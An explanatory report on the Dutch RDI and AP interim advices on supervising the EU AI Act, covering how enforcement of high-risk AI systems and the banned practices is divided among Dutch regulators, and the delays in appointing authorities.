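# The RDI and AP interim advices on supervising the EU AI Act in the Netherlands, 2023–2024

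## What the two letters were and how the supervisors wrote them

Two Dutch supervisors wrote to their government on 7 November 2023 and 16 May 2024 about who should enforce the European Union's AI Act in the Netherlands. They were the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure and radio equipment, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority. They wrote on behalf of a working group of more than twenty supervisors.

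In the first letter, the supervisors proposed in outline that AI in products already covered by safety law, such as toys and medical devices, should stay with the five bodies that now inspect those products. For other high-risk uses of AI, such as in schools or hiring, they described two options without choosing between them. They made that choice in the second letter, recommending that the AP check AI in most of those other fields, with finance and critical infrastructure as the main exceptions, and enforce all of the Act's bans.

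Both letters are interim advices. The final advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), followed on 7 November 2024. It includes the two letters as annexes and is on the RDI's website, which makes it the most convenient source for all three.

### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force in August 2024. Its requirements depend mostly on an AI system's purpose. Article 5 bans a short list of uses, called prohibited practices, which include manipulation, social scoring and the scraping of face images for facial recognition.

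High-risk AI systems come next, and may be sold and used only if they meet strict product requirements. The AP's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, gave training, transparency and human control as examples in a press release on the second letter, the RDI's *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly*. The provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, must show beforehand that the system complies. The system then gets a CE marking, as lifts, mobile phones and toys have for years.

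A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products regulated by the EU laws it lists, such as those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to public and essential private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. In their first letter, the supervisors estimated that these eight areas would include about 25 to 30 concrete applications.

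Two more sets of rules do not follow this division. Under Article 50, which also covers systems that are not high-risk, people must know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must in principle disclose it. The makers of general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, have separate duties. The European Commission's AI Office supervises those models itself.

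Most of the remaining enforcement falls to national authorities and is called market surveillance. The term comes from product safety law, where a market surveillance authority checks goods and can have them corrected or withdrawn. The final advice from the AP and the RDI gives an example in which nearly every secondary school in the country uses the same AI system to assess pupils, and the system turns out to breach the Act's requirements and possibly to discriminate. The market surveillance authority can then instruct the producer to recall and repair the system, and can restrict its sale and use in the meantime. Unlike an education inspectorate, which looks at schools, the authority can act against the whole chain, from the provider through importers and distributors to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

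Each member state had to decide which bodies would get this power, although the Act limits the choice in some areas. For financial services it points to the existing financial supervisors, and for law enforcement, migration and the courts it points to the data protection authority or a body that meets comparable conditions. The choice was fairly clear for AI in regulated products, since five Dutch bodies already did market surveillance under the Annex I laws. It was harder for Annex III, because its areas, apart from critical infrastructure, were mostly outside the remit of those five bodies, and several of the inspectorates that knew the areas well, such as the education inspectorate, had never been market surveillance authorities.

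### Why the RDI and the AP

According to the opening lines of both letters, ministers asked the RDI for advice because it chaired the *Werkgroep Toezicht op AI*, the supervisors' working group on AI, and the AP because it was the coordinating supervisor of algorithms.

The RDI was one of the five product supervisors, through its work on radio equipment. According to a government letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, it could also act, for example, on algorithms that keep telecoms networks stable and secure. The RDI told members of parliament in its 2024 *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI* that it had a working AI safety and security lab. By October 2023 it also led a European working group of AI supervisors and was starting a project with UNESCO and the European Commission to train such supervisors, according to a speech by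 an employers' leader, Vijselaar (2023), *Het belang van toezicht op AI voor de industrie*.

The AP's role was newer. As data protection authority, it could already fine organisations whose algorithms processed personal data unlawfully. In December 2021 the parties forming a new government agreed on an "algorithm supervisor" with a wider remit, which would watch for discrimination, arbitrariness and lack of transparency. The childcare benefits scandal had helped make algorithms a political issue. The interior ministry gave the AP the task from January 2023 and explained it to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). The AP was to identify risks that cross sectors, improve cooperation between supervisors and promote a shared interpretation of the rules. It set up a new department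 for this, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes.

The budget was small, at €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026. *Scenario's algoritmetoezicht* (2022), which the consultancy Privacy Company wrote for the ministry, noted that this money was not meant for any future authority under the AI Act.

Members of parliament had asked whether the AP, as coordinator, could overrule other supervisors on algorithms. State Secretary Van Huffelen answered in May 2023 that it could not, in a second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023) from the same ministry. Each supervisor decided how to use its own powers. Chairing a working group didn't give the RDI authority over the others either, so the AP and the RDI could only send advice that the other supervisors were willing to support.

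### How the supervisors reached agreement

The supervisors were already cooperating before the request. The interior ministry reported in 2022 that an informal working group, which included government auditors, had met since 2020 to exchange knowledge and cases. By May 2023 the Inspectieraad (Inspectorates Council) had an AI working group with more than twenty members.

On 27 March 2023 Van Huffelen had also met seven supervisors active in the digital field. According to the ministry's account, they wanted a structure without gaps, in which they would not interfere with each other's powers. Some pointed to the risks of having too many consultation bodies. The cabinet planned a broader meeting before the summer, this time on the AI Act and the supervisory tasks it might bring.

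The supervisors held several workshops for the first letter, and consulted further afterwards, to reach a shared understanding of what the new task involved. The second letter took more detailed work. They went through Annex III area by area, noted which existing supervisors were involved in each, and mapped each supervisor's aims, role, scope of mandate and powers. In another series of workshops they wrote a sheet (*fiche*) for each Annex III category, setting out the considerations behind the options for assigning market surveillance. They also checked where the Act prescribed a certain kind of authority. The second letter gives the outcome in a table with explanation but leaves out the sheets, so it does not show who argued for what.

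Two boards then had to agree. The first was the Inspectorates Council, where the heads of the national inspectorates meet. It had 14 members, representing 8,800 staff, according to the Inspectieraad's *Toezicht op de kaart* (2024). The second was the Algorithm and AI Chamber of the SDT, a cooperation platform for digital supervisors. The consumer and competition authority ACM, the financial markets authority AFM, the media authority CvdM and the AP had founded the SDT in 2021. They announced the chamber in March 2023 and said other regulators would join in, according to ACM's *SDT members to expand their collaboration regarding digital regulation*. Together, the two boards covered ministry inspectorates and independent regulators.

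| | First interim advice | Second interim advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorates Council agreed | 17 October 2023 | 1 May 2024 |
| SDT Algorithm and AI Chamber agreed | 26 October 2023 | 25 April 2024 |
| Date of the letter | 7 November 2023 | 16 May 2024 |
| Discussed with the government | 1 December 2023 | 16 May 2024 |

These approvals carry some weight because both senders had a stake in the outcome. The letters propose the AP and the RDI as coordinators, and the second would give the AP by far the largest new role. Other supervisors approved the text even though some of them might have claimed part of that role. But a board's consent to a joint letter is weak evidence of how strongly each member supported it, and in the first letter the supervisors wrote that each still had to judge whether a market surveillance role suited its existing work.

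In the press release, the RDI mentions "20 other" supervisors that "may play a role" in supervising AI. Including the two senders, the total is 22, which is consistent with the working group's "more than twenty". Neither the press release nor the letters include a full list, but the letters, the final advice and the SDT's membership together give twelve names.

| Supervisor | Field | Where it meets AI under the Act |
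|---|---|---|
| NVWA | Food and consumer products | Toys and other consumer goods |
| ILT | Environment and transport | Road traffic, water supply |
| Arbeidsinspectie (NLA) | Labour | Professional machinery, lifts, employment |
| IGJ | Health and youth care | Medical devices, emergency calls |
| Inspectie van het Onderwijs | Education | Schools and vocational training |
| IJenV | Justice and security | Police, migration, emergency services |
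| IBTD | Taxes, benefits and customs | Decisions on public benefits |
| AFM | Financial markets | Credit scoring, insurance pricing |
| DNB | Central bank | Credit scoring, insurance pricing |
| ACM | Consumers and markets | Manipulation, social scoring |
| College voor de Rechten van de Mens | Human rights and equal treatment | Discrimination and other fundamental rights |
| CvdM | Media | Generated content, deepfakes |

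The second letter also mentions the mining and nuclear safety supervisors, SodM and ANVS, whose work may involve critical infrastructure. Its table shows which supervisors' work relates to each area, not who attended the workshops. The group acknowledged in the letter that some sector supervisors had not expressly taken part in the drafting.

### What each letter covered and what it left for later

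When the first letter went out, negotiators in Brussels were still working on the Act. The supervisors said their advice only outlined the future roles. They thought it too early to assign those roles before the text was final, especially since the contents of Annex III would help determine who could be considered for them. They did propose that the RDI coordinate supervision of AI in products and the AP coordinate supervision under Annex III, with each building up general expertise on AI that other supervisors could draw on. They wrote that the details still had to be worked out for the bans, the transparency duties, generative AI and the fundamental rights authorities. These authorities already enforce EU fundamental rights law and gain extra rights to information and cooperation under the Act.

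The letter as sent, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur's *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening* (2023), differs a little from the reprint. It is signed by Wolfsen for the AP and Inspector General Angeline van Dijk for the RDI. It is addressed to Minister Adriaansens of Economic Affairs and Climate and State Secretary Van Huffelen, although the final advice also lists the minister for Legal Protection among the letter's recipients. In a closing paragraph missing from the reprint, the supervisors wrote that they aimed to deliver worked-out advice in the first quarter of 2024.

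The supervisors sent the second letter about six weeks late. By then they could work from nearly final texts of the Act, so this letter is firmer than the first. It covers the high-risk areas of Annex III, the prohibited practices, the choice of fundamental rights authorities, and the regulatory sandbox, a setting in which a provider can test an AI system in consultation with supervisors. The supervisors expected the Act to enter into force that same month, but it did so three months later. They pressed for authorities to be appointed quickly because the bans would apply first.

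The supervisors postponed AI in Annex I products, the transparency duties and the Dutch contribution to the AI Board, where member states coordinate their approach. They also postponed the question of who should appoint the organisations that assess AI systems before sale. The final advice covered these subjects, along with supervision of systems built on general-purpose models. The cabinet told parliament how it intended to organise the supervision in a letter dated 20 April 2026 (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026).

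The Act's numbering changed during the negotiations, so some references in the letters do not match the final text. The list of product laws that the first letter calls Annex II is Annex I in the final Act, while Annex III kept its number. The second letter mixes the old and new numbering. Its closing paragraphs refer to Annex I, but a note under its main table still refers to Annex II. One footnote cites the rule on who may supervise AI in law enforcement as Article 74(8), its number in the final Act, and a later footnote cites it as Article 63(5), its number in the draft.

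## Sector supervisors or one broad authority for high-risk AI

In their first letter, the AP and the RDI described two options for supervising the eight areas of Annex III. Under the first, the "nearest" sector supervisor would hold the market surveillance power in each area. For example, the education inspectorate would check AI for schools, and the labour inspectorate would check AI for hiring. Under the second, a single broad authority would hold that power in many areas and draw on the sector supervisors' knowledge.

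The supervisors wanted to weigh the options separately for each area of Annex III. They noted that some uses of AI, for instance in access to public services, did not belong to any one sector supervisor. The Netherlands would therefore need a broad authority in any case, though how much work to give it was still undecided.

### The case for each option

The best argument for the sector supervisors is that an AI system's effects depend on where and how people use it. An education inspector, for example, is better placed than a software specialist to notice that teachers copy a program's marks without checking them. In their second letter, the RDI and AP accepted that the sector supervisors had a good view of the risks of AI in schools, at work and in government.

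It also helps if one supervisor applies all the rules an organisation must follow. The AP and the RDI made this argument for finance, where the AI Act overlaps with existing law, writing that the two sets of rules could only work well together if the same supervisors handled both. Finance is a special case, because on some points the Act treats institutions that follow the financial rules as meeting its requirements. But a school or an employer can also break both sector rules and the AI Act with one system.

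Under the proposed division, the financial supervisors AFM and DNB would check a bank's credit scoring, while the AP would check the software that the same bank uses to select staff. In its *Consultatiereactie* of May 2026, the Dutch banking association NVB wrote that a sector supervisor with relevant expertise would be the logical choice for employment. It saw no reason why banks could not stay with AFM and DNB there too, since the requirements for high-risk systems are the same throughout Annex III. Banks naturally prefer supervisors they already know, but if the requirements are the same everywhere, a single authority could also apply them.

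One argument for a broad authority is that it could supervise a company's AI across sectors. Wolfsen, the AP's chairman, said in the RDI's press release that companies often develop AI for more than one sector, and that it was efficient to bundle the specialist knowledge needed to check it. Suppose a company sells the same program for ranking people to colleges for admissions and to employers for recruitment. Two sector supervisors would have to examine it, each would see only some of the complaints, and they might reach different conclusions about the same defect. A broad authority would see all the complaints and could deal with the company once.

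### Why the supervisors mostly chose the broad authority

By the second letter, the supervisors had concluded that appointing the sector supervisors did not make sense in most areas. One reason was that market surveillance covers the whole supply chain, which includes many companies outside the sector concerned.

This is convincing for education, where the inspectorate deals with schools. It is less convincing for employment, because the labour inspectorate already does market surveillance of lifts and professional machinery and so is used to manufacturers. The first letter partly answers this objection by saying that the new task might involve different kinds of companies and applications from those some existing market surveillance authorities knew. A lift manufacturer has little in common with a maker of recruitment software. The AP already dealt with IT companies as data protection authority.

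Another reason was that a sector supervisor would have to learn to use product-law powers, such as having a system taken off the market after an incident. These powers can be far from an inspectorate's normal work. For example, the draft implementing act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, would let investigators use a false identity to get access to an AI system. But the AP had no experience as a market surveillance authority either. The supervisors acknowledged that the AP would have to prepare for the role, and that product supervision works differently from data protection supervision. The need to learn these powers is therefore a good reason to prepare one organisation instead of several, but it doesn't show that the organisation should be the AP.

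The supervisors also wanted an authority with broad expertise on fundamental rights. A sector supervisor may protect particular rights in its field, but the Act also concerns equal treatment, privacy and legal protection. The AP already had some of this expertise through its algorithms department. In a footnote, the AP and the RDI added that the AP's data protection powers go beyond privacy, because it can already act when the processing of personal data leads to discrimination or harms the protection of children. Those powers still depend on the use of personal data, and equal treatment is the field of the human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens. The supervisors expected the fundamental rights authorities to help the market surveillance authorities see the full range of risks, which suggests that they did not think the AP could do this alone.

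Cost was another argument against leaving high-risk AI to the sector supervisors, since each would need a wider remit and its own AI specialists. This is plausible, but the supervisors gave no figures. A broad authority may also save less than it seems to, because the sector supervisors would still need to build up knowledge of AI in their own fields and consult the AP often. The letters include requests for money for both.

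Probably the best argument for choosing the AP in particular is that the Act's conditions for law enforcement, migration, the courts and democratic processes already pointed to it. If the AP had to become a market surveillance authority for these areas anyway, adding education and employment would take less effort than preparing more inspectorates from scratch. The supervisors took the Act's conditions into account but did not make this argument explicitly.

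In its letter of 20 April 2026, the cabinet similarly said it wanted to build up knowledge in one place and avoid fragmentation (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie*, 2026). The letter offers only limited support for the supervisors' reasoning, because the cabinet took their advice as its starting point.

Several parties in parliament worried that the system would still have too many supervisors. In written questions published in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the VVD asked the cabinet to justify spreading the work over ten authorities at all, and the CDA and JA21 asked how the cabinet would prevent those authorities from interpreting the Act differently.

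### The proposed allocation

The second letter assigns the areas as follows.

| Annex III area | Sector supervisors involved | Proposed market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | RDI | AP |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | RDI, ILT | RDI or ILT, depending on the field |
| 3. Education and vocational training | Education inspectorate | AP |
| 4. Employment | Labour inspectorate | AP |
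| 5a. Public benefits and services | IBTD, labour inspectorate | AP |
| 5b. Creditworthiness and credit scores | AFM, DNB | AFM and DNB for financial services, otherwise AP |
| 5c. Pricing of health and life insurance | AFM, DNB | AFM and DNB for financial services, otherwise AP |
| 5d. Emergency calls and dispatch | IGJ, IJenV | AP |
| 6. Law enforcement | IJenV | AP |
| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | IJenV | AP |
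| 8. Courts and democratic processes | None listed | AP, with a reservation about judicial independence |

AFM and DNB would be responsible only where an AI system is directly connected with providing financial services. Organisations outside the financial sector also develop and use credit scores, and the AP could supervise those organisations. The supervisors left it to AFM and DNB to work out the exact boundary.

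For critical infrastructure, the transport inspectorate ILT would usually supervise road traffic and water supply, and the RDI would usually cover digital infrastructure, gas, heating and electricity. Each would handle products in its existing field, even if they strictly fell under another category, and the two would settle borderline cases together.

The reservation about the courts comes from the Act, which bars market surveillance from affecting judges' independence in their judicial work. The supervisors proposed the AP but wrote that they still had to explore what this condition would mean in practice. The cabinet later chose other authorities for the courts.

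The supervisors' proposal for emergency calls is the hardest to explain by their own reasons. They acknowledged that a system that ranks calls wrongly can endanger people's health, and the health inspectorate IGJ already does market surveillance of medical devices. They still proposed the AP as supervisor and asked it to work closely with IGJ and the justice inspectorate IJenV. In a note under their table, which no entry refers to, they wrote that one small area needs more thought because it has no obvious link with any of the market surveillance authorities. The note is probably about emergency calls.

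### Why the product supervisors keep Annex I

For Annex I, the supervisors also started from the principle of following existing supervision where possible. None of the objections to the education inspectorate applied to the five product supervisors, which already did market surveillance and knew the products. The Act takes the same approach, and the cabinet later added that this approach prevents several supervisors from checking the same product.

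Some cases are still unclear. The final advice gives the example of a machine for professional use, which falls under the labour inspectorate. If its AI fails and it produces unsafe food, the NVWA, the food and consumer product authority, also has an interest. The supervisors could not yet say which authority would be responsible. They proposed that the RDI take up cases that go beyond one supervisor's field, after consulting the others, and that it get the legal power to do so.

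### Safeguards for the sector supervisors

Under the second letter, the sector supervisors would keep all their existing tasks and powers. For example, the education inspectorate could still use education law to act against a school that uses AI badly. The supervisors wanted market surveillance to strengthen this work without hindering it. The inspectorates for education, labour, justice and taxes would help set priorities for market surveillance and identify risks. They would report problems in their sectors and receive information in return, with regular meetings at both staff and director level. The letter also suggests temporary staff exchanges.

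Supervisors with a say in priorities still have no right to decide them, so much depends on what the supervisors agree among themselves. In the final advice, they asked for a legal basis for one general cooperation agreement, with separate agreements between pairs of supervisors where necessary. The draft implementing act requires a cooperation protocol between the authorities appointed under the AI Act, which do not include the education inspectorate. The draft also allows the minister to arrange the exchange of information with other supervisors, but its chapter on cooperation does not give them a say in priorities.

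### What the RDI and the AP would coordinate

The RDI would coordinate supervision under Annex I and concentrate on technical expertise, while the AP would coordinate Annex III and concentrate on fundamental rights. Under the final advice, each product supervisor would still need to know enough to judge the impact of AI in its own field, and would turn to the RDI with harder technical questions. The RDI would also collect information for reports to the European Commission and raise problems that nobody else was dealing with.

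As coordinators, the AP and the RDI would have no authority over the other market surveillance authorities, each of which would take the lead when using its own powers. This protects the authorities' independence, but it also means that the AP and the RDI would have to rely largely on persuasion to get a uniform interpretation of the Act. JA21 asked the cabinet what instruments the two would have to enforce coordination.

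The sandbox for testing AI systems would follow the same pattern. The RDI and the AP would organise the projects and make sure that the authorities applied the Act consistently. But the authority most closely involved with the system would lead each project and make the decisions during the test, because it might later have to supervise the system. The RDI and the AP would invite all the supervisors to join each project, since a provider may also have to comply with other laws, such as consumer law or equal treatment law. The draft implementing act also makes the market surveillance authorities jointly responsible for a sandbox, with each handling the systems it would supervise on the market.

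### A grading system in nearly every school

The final advice gives an example of how the division of work could turn out in practice, in which nearly all secondary schools use a faulty grading system.

Under the proposed allocation, the AP could order the producer to recall the system and act against schools that had failed in their duties as deployers. The education inspectorate could not order a recall, but it could examine whether a school had met its responsibilities under education law, for example by looking into how teachers had used the results. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, as a fundamental rights authority, could prompt the AP to investigate the system. If the processing of pupils' data was unlawful, the AP could also use its separate powers as data protection authority.

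A recall would deal with the defect in all the schools at once, which the education inspectorate could hardly do by visiting them one by one. But it would also leave nearly every secondary school without the system it uses to assess pupils, and the disruption could be serious if this happened shortly before the exams. The AP would know most about the defect, while the inspectorate would know more about how schools could manage without the system. The supervisors therefore wanted the two to plan the intervention together, so that teaching could continue while they controlled the risks.

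If the education inspectorate had been the market surveillance authority, it could have weighed the defect against the disruption by itself, which is an advantage of the sector option. But it would also have had to investigate the software and oversee a kind of company it did not normally supervise. If the same company had sold a similar system to employers, the labour inspectorate would have had to open its own case.

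The final advice does not settle what happens if the AP and the inspectorate disagree. The supervisors suggested agreements on warning each other before an intervention, consulting about it and handling disagreements, but they still had to work out the procedure. The AP would presumably make the final decision, since it would have the power to order the recall.

### The AP's interest in the outcome

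The AP, which co-wrote the advice, would be the only market surveillance authority in eight of the table's eleven rows and share that role in two more. It would also enforce the bans. This raises the question of whether the AP's own interest influenced the result.

The other supervisors' approval and their part in the area-by-area comparison count against that suspicion. But they also had reason to be glad that the work went elsewhere, because market surveillance was a large new task without guaranteed funding, and they had already questioned whether it suited the sector supervisors. Their approval is good evidence that they did not want the role, but weaker evidence that the AP was the best choice for it.

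The letters compare sector supervisors with a broad authority in some detail, but do not compare the AP with other candidates for the broad role. The RDI was an obvious candidate, as it already did market surveillance and had an AI lab. The Act's conditions for law enforcement, migration and the courts are a good reason to prefer the AP, and the RDI itself signed the advice. Still, the recommendation would have been more convincing if the supervisors had explained why they preferred the AP to the RDI for areas such as education and employment.

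The AP would also have several roles. As a fundamental rights authority, it could ask the market surveillance authority for cooperation, and in most areas that authority would be the AP itself. The supervisors noted this in the second letter, and the AP said it wanted to keep the new task recognisably separate within its organisation. But in 2026 the NVB complained that it was not always clear whether the AP was acting as privacy supervisor, market surveillance authority or coordinator. The draft implementing act would require the AP to separate the staff for its AI Act tasks from those for its other work. A board member other than the chair would be responsible for the AI Act tasks, and the AP could not make decisions on them without that member's vote.

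## Banned practices and the other roles that could not wait

Enforcing the bans in Article 5 had to start before any of the other tasks proposed for the AP. In the second letter, the AP and the RDI said that appointing an authority for the bans was especially urgent. The bans would apply six months after the Act entered into force, and authorities could impose penalties after a year.

Unlike toys and lifts, the banned practices had no market surveillance authority yet, and the AP would need a legal appointment and time to prepare. The supervisors asked the ministries to start talks soon. In its press release a few weeks later, the RDI added that companies and organisations would need timely guidance as well as enforcement.

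### The timetable

In the middle column below, the later dates follow from the intervals in the second letter, counted from the expected start in May 2024.

| Step | Timetable assumed in May 2024 | Date under the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | May 2024 | 1 August 2024 |
| Member states name fundamental rights authorities | August 2024 | 2 November 2024 |
| Bans apply | November 2024 | 2 February 2025 |
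| Member states appoint authorities, penalties apply | May 2025 | 2 August 2025 |

The government therefore had about three more months for each step than the supervisors had expected. It named the fundamental rights authorities in the autumn of 2024, but by early December 2026 it still had not appointed a supervisor for the banned practices.

Part of the gap comes from the Act itself. The bans applied throughout the EU from February 2025, but member states did not need to have authorities or penalties in place until 2 August 2025. The Netherlands has been late since then.

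### The eight bans and the case for the AP

The second letter groups the bans as follows and proposes the AP as market surveillance authority for all of them. The middle column summarises Article 5.

| Ban | What it covers | Sector supervisors involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometric identification for law enforcement | Recognising people remotely and in real time in public places, with exceptions | IJenV |
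| 2. Biometric categorisation | Inferring traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data | None listed |
| 3. Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | None listed |
| 4. Scraping of face images | Collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage for facial recognition databases | None listed |
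| 5. Predictive policing | Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | IJenV |
| 6. Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | ACM, AFM |
| 7. Exploitation of vulnerabilities | Taking advantage of age, disability or social or economic situation, with significant harm | ACM, AFM |
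| 8. Social scoring | Rating people on behaviour or personal traits, leading to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | ACM |

For the first five bans, the supervisors relied on the close connection with Annex III, where they had already proposed the AP for biometrics and law enforcement. This is a good reason, because similar systems can be banned in one case and high-risk in another. Software that reads emotions from faces is banned if an employer uses it on staff, but is generally high-risk if a shop uses it on customers. A police tool that predicts crime is banned if it relies on profiling alone, but may be high-risk if it also uses objective facts about a person's involvement in crime. An authority has to know whether a system is banned before it can check the high-risk requirements, so if bans and high-risk systems had separate authorities, both would have to decide whether the system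 is banned.

The connection is looser for scraping, which has no high-risk counterpart. The supervisors linked it to biometric identification, where collections of scraped faces are useful, and pointed out that data protection law already covers much of the same conduct. A court or an independent administrative body must approve biometric identification in law enforcement, and the supervisors had not yet worked out how market surveillance would relate to that approval.

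The RDI and AP gave a different argument for who should supervise the bans on manipulation, exploitation and social scoring. They wrote that these bans touch on data protection, privacy and the prevention of surveillance, and that it would be efficient to give them to the authority that already had most of the others. The privacy argument is fairly weak for manipulation. In its letter of 20 April 2026, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat acknowledged that manipulation often, but not always, involves personal data. For example, a chatbot could use the same deceptive script on everyone without knowing anything about them.

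The cabinet's better reason, given in the same letter, was that manipulation and exploitation can happen in any field, including those without a sector supervisor. A supervisor with a general remit therefore has to enforce these bans, which fits the AP's role as coordinating supervisor of algorithms.

### The overlap with the ACM and the AFM

The ACM enforces consumer law and the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Both overlap with the bans on manipulation and exploitation and, to a lesser extent, with the ban on social scoring.

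If a web shop used a chatbot that falsely claimed that products were running out to make customers buy, the ACM could already act against the shop for misleading consumers. The AP, once appointed, could investigate whether the chatbot was a prohibited practice, but it would have to show that the deception caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The ACM's case would probably usually be easier to prove. The AP's case would be more useful if a company sold the same chatbot to hundreds of shops, because the AP could then act against the seller.

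To manage this overlap, the supervisors asked the AP and the ACM to cooperate closely, exchange information and align their supervision strategies. They did not propose making the ACM a market surveillance authority for any of the bans, and the cabinet did not include it among the ten authorities in its 2026 proposal. The ACM keeps its existing powers, so it and the AP will still have to agree which of them handles a case like the web shop's.

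In May 2024 the supervisors proposed that the AP supervise the bans on manipulation and exploitation, but added in a note that the AFM was also a conceivable supervisor where AI systems were used for financial services. Financial law already prohibits some manipulation and deception, and the AFM and the Ministry of Finance were to examine this overlap before anyone made a definite proposal.

The supervisors settled the matter in their final advice of November 2024, which recommended that the AFM supervise both bans for financial institutions. The recommendation is one sentence at the end of a paragraph about transparency duties, and the advice gives no separate reasons for it.

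The cabinet adopted it in April 2026 as the only exception to the AP's responsibility for the bans. The cabinet explained that the AFM already enforces rules meant to stop financial institutions from manipulating or exploiting consumers, such as those on careful service, product design and misleading information. DNB would share supervision of high-risk AI in finance with the AFM, but it is not part of the exception.

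Neither the supervisors nor the cabinet explained why the AFM's existing work justified an exception while the ACM's did not. One likely reason is that financial institutions are much easier to define as a separate group than consumer markets, which include most of the economy. An exception for the ACM could have left the AP with little of the manipulation ban to supervise.

The exception also splits supervision awkwardly within finance, because the AP remains responsible for social scoring by banks. If a bank rated loan applicants on behaviour unrelated to their finances, AFM and DNB would supervise the system as credit scoring, while the AP would decide whether it was banned social scoring. The supervisors had tied the bans to the high-risk uses to avoid this kind of split.

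### Bans without a supervisor

The bans have been binding in the Netherlands since 2 February 2025, with or without an implementing act, because an EU regulation applies directly. The cabinet said so in April 2026. A person harmed by a prohibited practice could presumably rely on the ban in a civil court, but no Dutch authority could enforce Article 5 itself.

Existing law covered part of the gap. The AP could use its data protection powers against most forms of face scraping, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, because these normally involve personal data. It also supervised data processing by the police under a separate EU directive, which was relevant to predictive policing. The ACM could act when algorithms misled consumers, and the AFM when financial institutions did so.

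These powers are weakest against the companies that make the systems. If an employer used software to read its employees' emotions, the AP could investigate the employer under data protection law and order it to stop. The AP would have much more difficulty acting against a developer that only sold the software and never handled the employees' data, and it could not use the AI Act to have the product withdrawn from the market. The AP might have to deal with each employer in turn.

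Supervision is also weak for manipulation without personal data, at least where consumer and financial law do not apply. The penalties in the Act could not be imposed either. They go up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to the article *Uitkleedapps verboden in de EU, maar handhaving hapert* on the website Brusselse Nieuwe (Bos, 2026).

Meanwhile, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) was working intensively with other supervisors on prohibited AI and holding consultations to involve the public in AI supervision, according to its February 2025 position paper for the Senate, *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*. The Algorithm and AI Chamber, where the supervisors discussed such questions, had met more than ten times since May 2023. This work could help organisations understand the bans and help supervisors agree on how to interpret them, but it could not replace the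 power to investigate and fine.

In the final advice, the supervisors asked the government to give priority to appointing market surveillance authorities, particularly for the bans. The government could perhaps have made the appointments for the bans sooner in a short separate law, since the AP was the proposed authority for almost all of them. It put all the appointments into one implementing act instead, so those for the bans had to wait until harder questions were settled, such as who should supervise AI in the courts. The cabinet wrote that it wanted to design the supervision carefully and accepted that the act would probably be late.

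### The new bans of 2026

The EU added to the list of bans before the Netherlands had a supervisor for the original eight. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, adding prohibited practices and postponing the deadlines for high-risk systems.

The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit or intimate content, including "nudification" apps that undress people in photos, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Sources differ on the number of additions. The Slovenian communications regulator AKOS (2026) mentions two new paragraphs in Article 5, while Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* mentions three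 new provisions.

Bos explains that the ban covers systems designed for these purposes as well as general AI systems whose providers do too little to prevent them. Dutch criminal law already prohibited making sexual deepfakes without consent. The new rule makes it possible to act against the company offering the tool, which matters because one app can have many users.

The cabinet's proposal makes the AP the supervisor of all prohibited practices apart from the AFM exception, and Bos also names the AP as the future supervisor of the new ban on undressing apps. The link with Annex III doesn't support this choice, since these apps have no high-risk counterpart. But the privacy argument is stronger than it was for manipulation, because the apps use photographs of real people. The ACM's work is again closely related, as platforms may host or spread the images.

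When the ban took effect, enforcement was not in place. Welingelichte Kringen's *Meldingen van AI-naaktbeelden vertienvoudigd* (2026), which relays reporting by RTL Nieuws, reports that the implementing act was not expected until sometime in 2027. Until then, the Netherlands cannot enforce the ban against Dutch providers, though the European AI Office monitors the large technology companies. Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online abuse, received ten times as many reports of AI-generated nude images in the first ten months of 2026 as in all of 2023.

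The problem extends beyond the Netherlands. Bos reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet designated a supervisor, and cites a German think tank's finding that nine in ten popular undressing sites were still accessible. The ban was only days old, so that figure is weak evidence of how well the ban will work once authorities can enforce it.

### The fundamental rights authorities

The other early deadline was easier to meet. Each member state had to name its fundamental rights authorities within three months of the Act's entry into force. These authorities already existed, so the government could name them without waiting for the implementing act.

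The role is useful because an authority that investigates how an organisation uses AI often lacks information about the system itself. Suppose the College voor de Rechten van de Mens suspects that an employer's recruitment software discriminates. The employer may not know how the software ranks candidates, but as a fundamental rights authority, the College could get information from the provider and use it in a case under equal treatment law. The supervisors thought the role especially important for systems that meet the Act's requirements but still endanger fundamental rights.

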